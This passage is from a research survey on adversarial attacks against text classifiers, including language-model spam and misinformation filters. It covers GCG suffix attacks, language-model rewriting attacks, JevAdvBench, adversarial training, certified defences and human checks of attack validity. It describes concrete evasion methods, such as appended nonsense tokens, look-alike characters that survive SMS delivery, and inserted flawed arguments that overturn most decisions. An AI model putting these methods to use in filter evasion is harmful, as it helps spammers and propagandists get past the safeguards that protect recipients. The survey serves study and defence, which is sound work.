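An LSTM, BERT and Gemma differ in design and training data as well as size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues avoided this problem by using Pythia, a family of ten language models with the same basic design and training text. As classifiers, the models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each one on 20,000 unaltered examples per task. They did the same with Qwen2.5, a newer family, in sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

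The attacks left the original message intact and added a few tokens, normally at the end. The main one, GCG, resembles HotFlip. It starts with ten arbitrary tokens, uses gradients to list promising replacements, tries a sample of them, keeps the best, and repeats. A black-box attack called BEAST builds 25 tokens one at a time. The added text is usually nonsense. For example, one legitimate email about a failed download ended with "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". A reader would find this odd but still give the email the same label.

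On film reviews, larger Pythia models were much harder to fool. Ten rounds of GCG fooled the smallest on almost 100% of the reviews it had classified correctly, and the largest on less than 20%. On spam, however, GCG succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to judge which of two words was longer. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to fool on film reviews, but not on spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's very large training set, much of it written by bigger models, narrowed the gap between its smaller and larger models.

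High accuracy on unaltered email did not guarantee robustness either. The smallest Pythia model already classified at least 98% of the spam and legitimate email correctly, and the largest at least 99%. If a few obvious words are enough to recognise most of the spam in this collection, training may do little to make a larger model learn more reliable cues.

Another way to compare models is to ask how much effort an attack needs. Howe and colleagues report that larger Pythia models consistently took more rounds to fool at a given rate, which is hard to square with their own result for spam after ten rounds. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. The researchers also measured effort as computation. If ρ is the success rate and κ the computation spent on the attack, they fit the line

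log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a × log₁₀(κ) + b.

The slope a measures how much an attacker gains from extra computation. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, ten times the computation raises this to about 9% with a slope of 1, but to only about 3% with a slope of 0.5. Larger models usually had smaller slopes, so extra computation helped the attacker less. Spam was again an exception, since extra computation helped BEAST more against larger models in both families.

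Computation is a fair measure of effort for an attacker who runs a copy of the model. A spammer who sends test messages to a company's filter uses the company's computers, so the number of queries matters more. Larger Qwen2.5 models had little or no advantage over smaller ones when effort was measured in queries.

Related work also disagrees about size. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) argues mathematically that greater capacity reduces the damage an attacker can do, but its proofs cover linear models. It presents its test on film-review sentences as a check that the data do not contradict the theory, not as a validation. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* compares versions of a model that rates chatbot answers, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion version was generally the hardest to fool, but attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often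 as size increased.

### Attacks written by language models

Better language models can also help the attacker. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, introduced an attack called TREPAT, which uses a language model to suggest changes. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the text into sentences or shorter phrases.
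2. It asks a language model for several rewordings of each piece, for example in a less formal style.
3. It compares each rewording with the original and breaks it down into separate changes.
4. It applies these changes one after another, keeps the five versions that most lower the classifier's confidence, and continues until the answer changes.

In the researchers' example, the model reworded "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." TREPAT can then try "surge in", "has caused" and "unease" separately or together. BERT-Attack replaces one word at a time, so it could not turn "is resulting in" into "has caused" in a single step.

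Each attack could send only 50 queries per text, because social media sites are thought to allow 10 to 100 posts a day. Under this limit, BERT-Attack never succeeded on a news article, since it sends one query for every word before changing anything. A simpler version of TREPAT, which submits each rewording whole, changed BERT's answer on 30% of the articles.

The researchers attacked the same four kinds of model as in BODEGA. These are the highest scores that any attack reached within 50 queries, over credible and non-credible texts together:

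| Task | LSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rumours | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Partisan news | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Propaganda | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The LSTM was again the easiest to fool on every task. Gemma was harder to fool than BERT on fact checking and partisan news, and easier on the other two tasks. BODEGA found BERT more robust than Gemma at fact checking, and this seems to be because a different attack happened to score best there. TREPAT took its wording from OLMo, a language model unrelated to BERT or Gemma. Under the same limit of 50 queries, BERT-Attack still scored slightly higher against Gemma than against BERT.

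Size did not matter much for the attacker's model either. The researchers tried six language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the smallest gave the best results on two of the four tasks.

### Large language models as classifiers

Gemma 7B is small by 2026 standards. A company can now use a much larger model as its filter by giving it only a written instruction. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked two models used this way, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, in *From Insight to Exploit*.

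They compared an earlier attack with their own adaptive attack. In the earlier attack, a language model makes typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without further guidance. In the adaptive attack, one language model explains why the classifier probably gave its answer, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth checks that the meaning is still similar. This repeats until the classifier's answer changes, for up to eight rounds. The adaptive attack uses only the classifier's label, not its confidence. The table gives the attack success rates.

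| Texts | Llama 3, unguided edits | Llama 3, adaptive | GPT-4o, unguided edits | GPT-4o, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 0.0% | 63.5% | 1.0% | 51.5% |
| Other spam | 0.0% | 61.3% | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Hate speech | 1.1% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 96.8% |
| Toxic comments | 0.0% | 86.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| False news claims | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.2% | 65.5% |

The adaptive attack fooled these models about half the time or more on every collection, and it needed far fewer queries than TextFooler typically does. Testing only the unguided edits would have made the models seem almost impossible to fool. However, some of the attack's successes may be messages that a reader would no longer call spam or hate speech, because the language model that judged whether the meaning had survived could be too lenient. With a simpler version of the attack, Llama 3 approved many rewrites that kept only fragments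 of the original.

The classifiers did better on phishing emails, but the attack was weaker. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), researchers used a single prompt to rewrite 189 phishing emails. The rewriting changed GPT-4o's answer on 8 emails, Claude Sonnet 4's on 24 and Grok-3's on none. But Grok-3 was also the least accurate of the three on a balanced set of phishing and legitimate mail, at 88%, so it may simply flag more email of every kind.

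Large models may fail because of how people fine-tune them, which could explain Gemma's failure. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) gives some evidence against this. It compares two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on claims rewritten to sound more persuasive. When given the relevant evidence, the fine-tuned version fell from 90.3% to 76.1% accuracy on one collection, and the version given only written instructions fell from 89.3% to 77.1%. When the attacker could pick the most damaging rewrite for each claim, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 15.3%, respectively. The comparison did not test Gemma's shortcut, so it doesn't rule that out as a cause.

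Models available in 2026 are also vulnerable. *Harder to Defend* (2026) reports that disguised rewrites of toxic Chinese posts fooled models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 families more than 60% of the time on average.

### Bad arguments work better than synonyms

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the sharpest contrast between small edits and other changes. It tests attacks on Jev, a language model from the company TypeSafe that returns a decision instead of text. Jev can give the probability that a statement is true, choose from a list of options or pick a level on a scale. The benchmark has 862 questions on subjects such as customer support and content moderation.

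For each question, a program tried many changes and used Jev's answers to guide the next attempt. A review by language models then removed altered texts that had changed the correct answer. These are the shares of correct decisions that some of the attacks overturned:

| Change | Decisions overturned |
|---|---|
| Options listed in a different order | 2.4% |
| One passage paraphrased | 8.0% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 9.1% |
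| Words misspelled | 24.1% |
| Someone's opinion about the answer added | 57.5% |
| Irrelevant background added | 67.4% |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer added | 77.2% |

Sending Jev the same text again produced a wrong answer only 0.17% of the time, so chance explains almost none of this. In one example, a customer asked how many disposable virtual cards they could make per day, and Jev correctly classified the question as about a limit. Misspellings, synonyms and a paraphrase did not change its answer. When the attacker added an argument that the question must be about the account balance, Jev classified it as "balance" with at least 96% confidence.

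The 9% success rate for synonyms against Jev is far below the 87% that TextFooler reached against BERT on short film reviews, but the two tests had different rules and tasks. JevAdvBench discarded 31% of the synonym replacements after review, while Jin and colleagues applied no comparable check before counting their successes. Jev is probably more resistant to synonyms than BERT, but the gap between the two rates overstates the difference.

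Jev, like older models, was easier to fool when an attack could search through many attempts. On a sample of 465 question-attack combinations, a single attempt overturned 13.1% of decisions and the full search overturned 43.2%. For misspellings, synonyms and paraphrases, a single attempt worked 0.8% of the time. Successful misspelling attacks needed a median of 578 queries, whereas those that added arguments, opinions or background needed about 24. A limit on queries would therefore stop many of the misspelling attacks but few of those that added material.

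Hu and colleagues also tried the altered texts on openly available models of the same type, without searching for new alterations. The success rate over all attacks was 51.7% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 45.5% for one with 9 billion, but the rates for three models with 4 billion ranged from 39.4% to 51.0%. These figures measure transfer from Jev, so attacking each model directly would probably succeed more often and might rank them differently.

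## Does training on altered text put deep models ahead?

Even if deep models are easy to fool at first, they might improve more than shallow ones when both train on altered text, because a network with many parameters has more room to learn that "fr3e" and "free" mean the same thing. This is hard to check because most researchers who try to make classifiers resist altered text work only with deep ones. Jia and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison by giving several kinds of model the same training. On film reviews, a convolutional network did slightly better than a model that ignores word order, and an LSTM did worse than both.

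### Attacking a model in order to train it

Adversarial training alternates between attacking a model and training it on the results. Howe and colleagues did it this way in their study of model size:

1. Fine-tune the classifier on unaltered texts.
2. Attack the latest version of the classifier and add 200 altered texts to a pool, each with its correct label.
3. Train the classifier on 1,000 texts, some from the pool and some unaltered.
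4. Go back to step 2.

Suppose an attack finds that the classifier labels "A drab plot and horrific acting spoil this film" as positive. That sentence goes into the training data with the label "negative". Once the classifier learns to label it correctly, the next attack needs a different sentence, perhaps a version with "muted" in it.

The loop is a rough way of solving a min-max problem. Write θ for the model's parameters, J for its loss, and S(x) for the permitted versions of text x. Training looks for the θ that minimises

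the average over texts of [ max over x′ in S(x) of J(f(x′), y) ].

The inner maximum is the loss on the worst version of each text, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, an attack finds a bad version but rarely the worst one, so a model can do well in training and still fail against a better search. According to Jia and colleagues, this happened in HotFlip, which used only a fast attack during training because a slower one was impractical. A slower search still fooled the trained models.

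Training on altered text is more exact for linear models, though they have fewer ways to use what they learn. A short formula gives a linear model's worst case under word replacement, so a defender can train on the true worst case without searching for it. Jia and colleagues mention that Globerson and Roweis did something similar in 2006, when they trained linear classifiers to withstand the deletion of input features.

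### Limits that hold for every permitted substitution

For deep models, Jia and colleagues replaced the inner maximum with something that they could compute, an upper limit on the loss. Their method is called interval bound propagation. Take the word "terrible" with two permitted substitutes, and suppose that each word's vector has only two numbers:

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
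| terrible | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| awful | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| horrific | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Whichever word the attacker picks, the first number lies between 0.4 and 0.9 and the second between 0.2 and 0.5. If a unit in the next layer computes twice the first number minus the second, its output can't exceed 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6 or fall below 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. The program passes these limits on to the following layer and continues until it has limits on the final score. If the answer is correct even at the worst end of that range, the program certifies the text.

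The limits are safe but can be too wide. The lowest output that any of the three words produces is 0.5, from "horrific". The lower limit is 0.3 because it combines the first number of "horrific" with the second number of "awful", although no word has both. Such errors can grow from layer to layer, which is why the method certified almost nothing for networks with ordinary training.

The researchers therefore trained networks to have narrow limits. They minimised

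(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper limit on the loss,

where κ sets how much the worst case counts. For film reviews, κ rose to 0.8. They also started with a small range of substitutions and widened it gradually.

The table gives lower and upper limits on each model's accuracy under the worst permitted substitutions. The lower limit is the share of texts that the method certified, and the upper limit is accuracy under the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. "Random alterations" means the researchers added four randomly altered copies of each training text.

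| Texts and model | Ordinary training | Random alterations | Training on the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, bag of words | 0.8–9.6% | 3.5–34.6% | 68.9–70.5% |
| Film reviews, convolutional network | 0.1–7.9% | 0.3–35.2% | 74.2–75.0% |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 0.0–6.9% | 0.0–33.0% | 63.0–64.7% |
| Sentence pairs, bag of words | 2.3–40.5% | 7.7–68.5% | 72.7–75.0% |
| Sentence pairs, attention network | 1.4–40.3% | 1.4–70.8% | 72.4–73.7% |

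The three ranges for film reviews in the last column don't overlap, so no stronger search could change the order of these trained models on these 1,000 reviews. Such certainty is rare in this field. The convolutional network beat the bag of words by 4 to 6 points, and the LSTM trailed the bag of words by 4 to 8. On sentence pairs the two ranges overlap, so the attention network, which weighs the words of each sentence against those of the other, had no clear advantage or disadvantage.

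The convolutional network's lead also depends on how the training is run. On a separate set of reviews, the method certified 72.5% for the convolutional network and 68.8% for the bag of words. When the researchers used the full range of substitutions and the full weight κ from the start, the bag of words led, 66.3% to 65.3%.

Training on the limits lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%, and the network classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly. Making it deeper or wider did not solve this. If deep models could be hardened further because they have more room to learn, the larger versions would probably have fit the training reviews better.

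The main weakness of this comparison is its choice of shallow model. The "bag of words" is the small network that averages word vectors rather than counting words, so it is much closer to a deep model than naive Bayes is. The comparison also includes no pretrained transformer, and the attacker could only replace words, not misspell or add them. The result is therefore evidence about whether word order and more complicated layers help when models are hardened equally, but it doesn't show how logistic regression would compare with BERT.

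Kaushik and colleagues trained shallow models and BERT on the same edited reviews. The shallow models improved more, but BERT had less room to improve and finished ahead. The edits reversed the correct label, so they taught the models to notice changes in meaning rather than to ignore harmless edits.

### Spam filters on real phones

The 2026 SMS study by Salman and colleagues shows what hardening can do for a current spam filter. The researchers first checked which hidden alterations survive delivery. They sent ten messages of each type from a Samsung phone to another Samsung and to an iPhone, both as ordinary SMS and over RCS, its internet-based successor. Invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact, but the sending app corrupted the control characters that reverse the order of the text. The test used one SIM card in one country, so other networks may treat these characters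 differently.

They then tested three phone apps, three online services and eleven openly available models. They had downloaded 33 models, but only these eleven would run. The first two columns below show results on ordinary messages, and the last two show results on 300 spam messages that the researchers altered. A dash means the paper doesn't report that result.

| System | Spam flagged | Legitimate messages flagged | Spam with spaces inserted | Spam with look-alikes |
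|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo, app | 92.0% | 4.1% | 47.3% | 41.2% |
| VeroSMS, app | 76.4% | 13.0% | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| SMS Shield, app | 72.6% | 7.9% | 51.4% | 42.7% |
| Plino, online service | 83.4% | 65.0% | – | – |
| OOPSpam, online service | 31.3% | 0.5% | – | – |
| SpamHunter, online service | 14.6% | 7.9% | – | – |
| Most accurate open model | 90.6% | 0.6% | 51.0% | 36.0% |

The online services were built for email or text in general, which may explain why they perform so poorly on SMS. The paper doesn't identify the models inside the apps, so we can't tell from the apps' results whether depth helps.

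The researchers next hardened a BERT model of their own, a small version with four layers and 28.8 million parameters. They altered a tenth of the spam in every way they had tested, added the results to the training data and retrained the model. To see whether the benefit carries over to unfamiliar tricks, they also trained a version on only two kinds of alteration, inserted letters and invisible characters. These are the shares of spam that each version caught:

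| Spam | Ordinary BERT | Trained on two alterations | Trained on all alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.0% | 99.7% | 97.9% |
| Spaces inserted | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Letters swapped | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Invisible characters | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Look-alikes | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that the benefit of training on altered text carries over almost completely to similar alterations but much less to different ones. The version trained on two alterations came within 2.3 points of the fully trained one on every visible edit it had not seen, but was 19.8 points behind on look-alikes. The second finding is more solid, because ordinary BERT already caught 94% to 97% of the visible edits, which left little room for improvement. Look-alikes were the only unfamiliar alteration that could be delivered and that had greatly reduced the model's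 detection rate, and training on other alterations recovered about two thirds of that loss.

The paper gives the source of the altered training messages for the fully trained version as the training set in one section and the test set in another. If they came from the test set, about 30 of the 300 messages used for the final test would also have been in training, which would slightly inflate the model's score.

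### Letting any one model raise the alarm

Salman and colleagues also used the BERT trained on two alterations in their combination with fastText and the LSTM, which counts a message as spam if any of the three models flags it. The combination caught 88.6% of the spam with look-alikes according to the paper's results table, or 91.42% according to its text. The same BERT alone caught 79.7%. Requiring two of the three models to agree lowered the combination's share to 48.6%.

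The price is more false alarms. Imagine 10,000 messages, of which 500 are spam. From the error rates in the paper, one can work out what each filter would do with them:

| Filter | Ordinary spam caught, of 500 | Legitimate messages flagged, of 9,500 | Spam with look-alikes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 495 | 29 | 41.3% |
| BERT trained on all alterations | 493 | 78 | 99.5% |
| Any of three, including BERT trained on two | 497 | 279 | 88.6% |
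| Any of seven with ordinary training | 499 | 1,079 | 85.0% |

More than a third of the messages flagged by the combination of three models would be legitimate, rising to about two thirds with all seven. Salman and colleagues advise against the larger combinations for channels that carry bank alerts and login codes, where a blocked message can lock someone out of an account. For an operator who expects look-alikes, training one model on them works better than combining models, since it catches more and flags fewer legitimate messages. Combining models is most useful against tricks nobody has thought of yet.

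These results don't show that deep models benefit more from training on altered text, because the researchers trained only BERT this way and compared it with a support vector machine that had never seen an altered message. A word-count model might also learn disguised spellings quickly, since each one that recurs in spam becomes a new word with a large weight. Lowd and Meek's linear email filters recovered almost fully after retraining on padded spam. The SMS messages had also been altered before training began, so the test doesn't show how BERT would perform against someone searching for its remaining weak points.

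### What size adds to adversarial training

Howe and colleagues ran new attacks on each model after adversarial training. They trained the Pythia models, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, over many rounds against GCG, an attack that appends nonsense tokens to a message. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size.

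Larger models needed fewer rounds of training, and so fewer altered texts, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round takes more computation on a larger model, and they used more computation in total. Models that were harder to fool before the training were still harder to fool afterward, but their advantage did not grow. This is evidence against the idea that larger models gain more robustness from the training, at least against the attack used in it.

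Size helped more when the attack changed. Training had placed the added tokens at the end of the message. When the researchers moved them to nine tenths of the way through, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness on spam, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, training did not reliably protect a model of any size. Training on random tokens, a weak attack, lowered GCG's success against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but it helped larger models less.

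On spam, Howe and colleagues also worked out how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. For every size of model, the attacker's computation rose proportionally more slowly than the defender's. If the slope on a logarithmic scale were 0.5, for instance, ten times as much training would make the attacker use only about three times as much computation. Larger models improved the balance for the defender, and the researchers suggest that defence could eventually need less computation than attack if the trend continues. All the models are transformers, so the trend can't be extended to a linear filter.

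### Certificates from random masking

Interval limits require access to a model's parameters and become loose in large networks. Random masking avoids both problems by treating the classifier as a black box. It hides most of the words in a text at random, runs the classifier on what remains, and repeats this many times. The most frequent label is the final answer.

Suppose that a text has n words, that each draw leaves s of them visible, and that an attacker changes d words. A draw that shows none of the changed words gives the same result for the original and the altered text. Writing C(n, s) for the number of ways to choose s words from n, the share of draws that show at least one changed word is

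Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).

The attacker can affect only the votes from draws that show at least one changed word, and Δ is the share of such draws. With two classes, the answer is therefore safe if the winning label's share of the votes minus Δ is still above one half. Suppose a review has 20 words, each draw shows four of them, and 90% of the votes are for "negative". If the attacker changes two words, Δ is 0.37, so at least 53% of the votes stay "negative" and the answer does not change. If the attacker changes three words, Δ is 0.51 and the guarantee fails. Because the program samples the draws, the guarantee holds with a stated probability, such as 95%.

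Hiding words also makes a text harder to classify. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hidden words with synonyms, discards versions whose meaning seems to have drifted, and takes the most common label among the rest. With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, it certified that the label would withstand an average of 1.58 changed words in sentences from film reviews and 3.51 in news items, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for plain masking.

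These figures are better read as estimates than as guarantees. The proof assumes that a hidden position gets the same filling in the original and the altered text, but CluCERT fills it with synonyms of the hidden word, and the attacker may have changed that word. Wang and colleagues also shrink Δ by a factor whose estimate assumes that the changed words are unrelated to the model's answer, but an attacker chooses words because the answer depends on them. The certificate also covers only the text left after a language model removes less important words.

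CluCERT protected Vicuna, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, better than plain masking did, but many direct attacks still succeeded. On film-review sentences, the TextBugger attack succeeded 41.3% of the time against CluCERT and 52.3% against plain masking. For DeepWordBug, the rates were 31.2% and 47.4%. The researchers ran the attacks with a public toolkit's default settings, and the paper reports no attacks designed to get around CluCERT. The defence would also require a lot of computation in a busy filter, as the researchers used 1,000 altered versions of each text.

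### Defences that detect or refuse altered text

*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines three defences for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The first rejects a text if the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. The second relies on training the model to express uncertainty. The third removes the strongest common direction from the text's internal vectors, on the theory that attacks exploit it. A small network then uses 31 measurements to choose among the three or weight their answers.

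On fact checking and question answering, the combination reduced attack success by up to 62.27%. The tests used standard attacks such as TextFooler and TextBugger, not attacks built to get past the three defences. Two of the three can also refuse to answer. If a spam filter does this, a person has to read the message or the operator has to guess.

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to detect altered texts. It uses ELECTRA, a model pretrained to spot words that another model had swapped into a text, to mark the five most suspicious tokens. The program masks these tokens, and the classifier labels the text again. If the classifier's confidence in its first answer has shifted by about 0.3 or more, the program reports an attack. In one news item, TextFooler-style substitutions had turned "fraud squad chief" into "hoax battalion leiter", and the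 classifier's label changed from science and technology to world news. Masking the suspicious words restored the correct label with 96% confidence.

RTD-Guard detected between 96.3% and 100% of altered texts across three collections and four word-replacement attacks, at a setting that wrongly flags 10% of unaltered texts. An operator with 9,500 legitimate messages would get 950 false alarms. The altered texts came from an existing benchmark, whose attacks had targeted BERT without the detector. An attacker who knew about RTD-Guard could reject any replacement that ELECTRA flags as suspicious, or spread the changes over more than five words. Zhu and colleagues report no test against such an attacker. One would be useful because, in the results of Raina and colleagues, a defence seemed to work only until the attack took it into account.

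RTD-Guard could in principle also protect a shallow model. It needs only the classifier's scores, and deleting the suspicious words worked nearly as well as masking them, so it could work with a word-count filter. The operator would then run a deep detector with a shallow classifier. Zhu and colleagues tested it only with BERT.

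## Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

An attack succeeds only if a reader would still give the altered text its original label. Attack programs usually check this with similarity scores, so some reported successes may not be real.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give examples of altered texts that keep their meaning and of others that lose it. In one review, a strict version of TextFooler changed "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" to "Skip the films", and BERT's answer went from negative to positive. A reader would still call the review negative, so this alteration is valid. Another review described a film as "always watchable yet hardly memorable". Ordinary TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT went from 83.9% negative to 99.8% positive. "Just memorable" is odd English, but it no longer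 means that the film is forgettable, so BERT's new answer is reasonable.

### Checks by the attacks' designers

Researchers who introduce an attack often report that it hardly affects readers' judgments. To test TextBugger, Li and colleagues had 297 online workers label 500 original and 500 altered texts, a mix of film reviews and toxic comments. The workers correctly labeled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. Alzantot and colleagues showed 20 volunteers 100 film reviews altered by their genetic attack, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label.

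Many of TextBugger's changes are misspellings such as "terrib1e", which readers can still understand, so its result is weak evidence about attacks that replace whole words. The genetic attack does replace whole words. Volunteers who compared its altered reviews with the originals rated the difference 2.23 on average, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). That is close to the middle of the scale, though Alzantot and colleagues call it small.

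Most other checks involved very few people. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports that earlier papers used three readers each for HotFlip, BAE and BERT-Attack, two for TextFooler and none for DeepWordBug. *LBA* (2026) still uses small samples to compare five attacks on BERT, taking 50 altered texts per attack from each of two review collections.

Some attack designers report less favorable figures. In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), volunteers' labels matched the original ones for 77% of altered news items and 84% of altered sentence pairs. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that readers classified only 71.5% of TextFooler's altered question pairs correctly, mostly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer". That paper presents a rival attack, so its researchers had an interest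 in TextFooler doing badly.

### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

Morris and colleagues argued that earlier studies had asked readers the wrong question. Jin and colleagues, for example, had asked two judges whether each altered sentence was similar to the original, and people may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words. Morris and colleagues instead asked people how far they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They collected ten answers per text for 100 texts from each combination of attack and collection, and set the threshold at an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

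In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested 100 individual replacements from each of four attacks on BERT. Ten online workers saw each replacement among its neighbouring words and rated, on a seven-point scale, whether it preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements and 3% of BAE's met the researchers' threshold, an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree").

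An altered text often contains several replacements, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if all of them pass. If a share q of replacements pass, and each passes or fails independently of the others, a text with i replacements is valid with probability

qⁱ.

With q = 0.24, the chance that a text keeps its meaning is 24% after one replacement, 5.8% after two and 1.4% after three. Averaging over the number of words that each attack replaces, the paper estimates that about 4% of TextFooler's successful texts and about 1% of BAE's keep their meaning.

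Hauser and colleagues think this estimate is too high, partly because readers probably object more when a text contains several changes. But it could also be too low. If every text had three replacements and the valid ones all fell in the same texts, 24% of the texts would be valid instead of 1.4%. The larger problem is that a replacement can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. "A muted plot" does not mean the same as "a dull plot", but a review that also complains of terrible acting is unfavourable with either phrase.

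Dyrmishi and colleagues asked a much larger group, 378 adults, to label reviews as positive or negative. Some reviews were originals, and nine word-replacement attacks had altered the others to fool DistilBERT. The participants gave the original label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered reviews. The attacks therefore account for about 17 points of the disagreement with the original labels on altered reviews, and the other 11 points would have arisen anyway.

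In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues also had readers judge the sentiment of altered film reviews, but these reviews had fooled RoBERTa. The table compares the three studies. A dash means the researchers did not test the attack.

| Attack | Hauser and colleagues: replacements that kept the meaning | Dyrmishi and colleagues: reviews given the original label | Mozes and colleagues: reviews that kept their sentiment |
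|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 93% |
| Genetic attack (faster version) | – | 84.2% | 86% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | – |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | – |
| SememePSO | – | 63.5% | 82% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 82% |

The four attacks that appear in both of the first two columns fall in the same order in each. BAE and BERT-Attack come last, probably because some of the words that BERT proposes are antonyms. The percentages differ so much between the columns because people were asked different questions. Workers rejected three quarters of TextFooler's replacements, but readers gave its altered reviews the right label nearly as often as unaltered ones. For BAE's altered texts, readers chose the right label 55.4% of the time, which is close to guessing.

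Text length may explain why the last column is higher than the middle one. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, whereas a full film review usually repeats its opinion. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". That reverses the sentence's meaning, but readers still rated the review as very negative, so RoBERTa's positive classification was wrong. Mozes and colleagues also left out texts that readers rated as exactly neutral on average, which may have raised their figures.

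### How stricter limits change success rates

Throwing out invalid texts after an attack corrects its success rate only roughly, because the attack stops at the first text that fools the classifier and might have found a valid one if it had continued. Morris and colleagues therefore made the attack's limits stricter from the start. They raised TextFooler's minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 (the TextFooler paper gives 0.7) to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between sentences, and added a grammar checker. They set both similarity limits at the level where readers agreed, on average, that the meaning had survived. The table shows the results against BERT.

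| Texts | Meaning rating, usual limits | Meaning rating, strict limits | Success rate, usual limits | Success rate, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs, first collection | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

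The limit on individual words made the most difference. Without it, success on short film reviews rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. A more thorough genetic search under the same strict limits helped little, succeeding on 12.0% of the short reviews with about 160 times as many queries. It also did slightly better than TextFooler's search when both used the usual limits. Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's higher published success rate came from looser limits rather than a better search.

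Hauser and colleagues made TextFooler compare each new version of a text with the original instead of the previous version. Its success rate against BERT then fell from 85% to 25% on news items and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences reduced these rates to 7.5% and 11.1%.

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) reports the same trade-off: as attacks became more successful, readers found the texts less readable. BERT is thus much harder to fool with good synonyms than the published success rates suggest. However, Hauser and colleagues found that readers accepted some replacements that Morris and colleagues' strict limits would have excluded. The success rate for valid replacements therefore probably lies between the rate under those limits and the usual rates.

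### Swapping words by hand

Mozes and colleagues tested whether people could find better word replacements than programs do. They asked 43 online workers to change individual words in film reviews while preserving meaning and grammar, and showed them RoBERTa's classification after each attempt. The workers fooled RoBERTa on 48.8% of 170 reviews. In a practice round without the instruction to preserve meaning and grammar, they had fooled it on 86%.

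Even with the instruction, other readers judged that only 58% of the altered reviews that fooled the classifier had kept their sentiment, so the workers produced a valid altered text for roughly 28% of the reviews. TextFooler succeeded on 99.4% of the same reviews, and 93% of those kept their sentiment. But the workers' valid texts took an average of only 11 queries, not counting those that the researchers used to highlight important words, compared with 515 for TextFooler. A spammer who can send only a few test messages might do better by hand than with a program.

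### Misinformation and single facts

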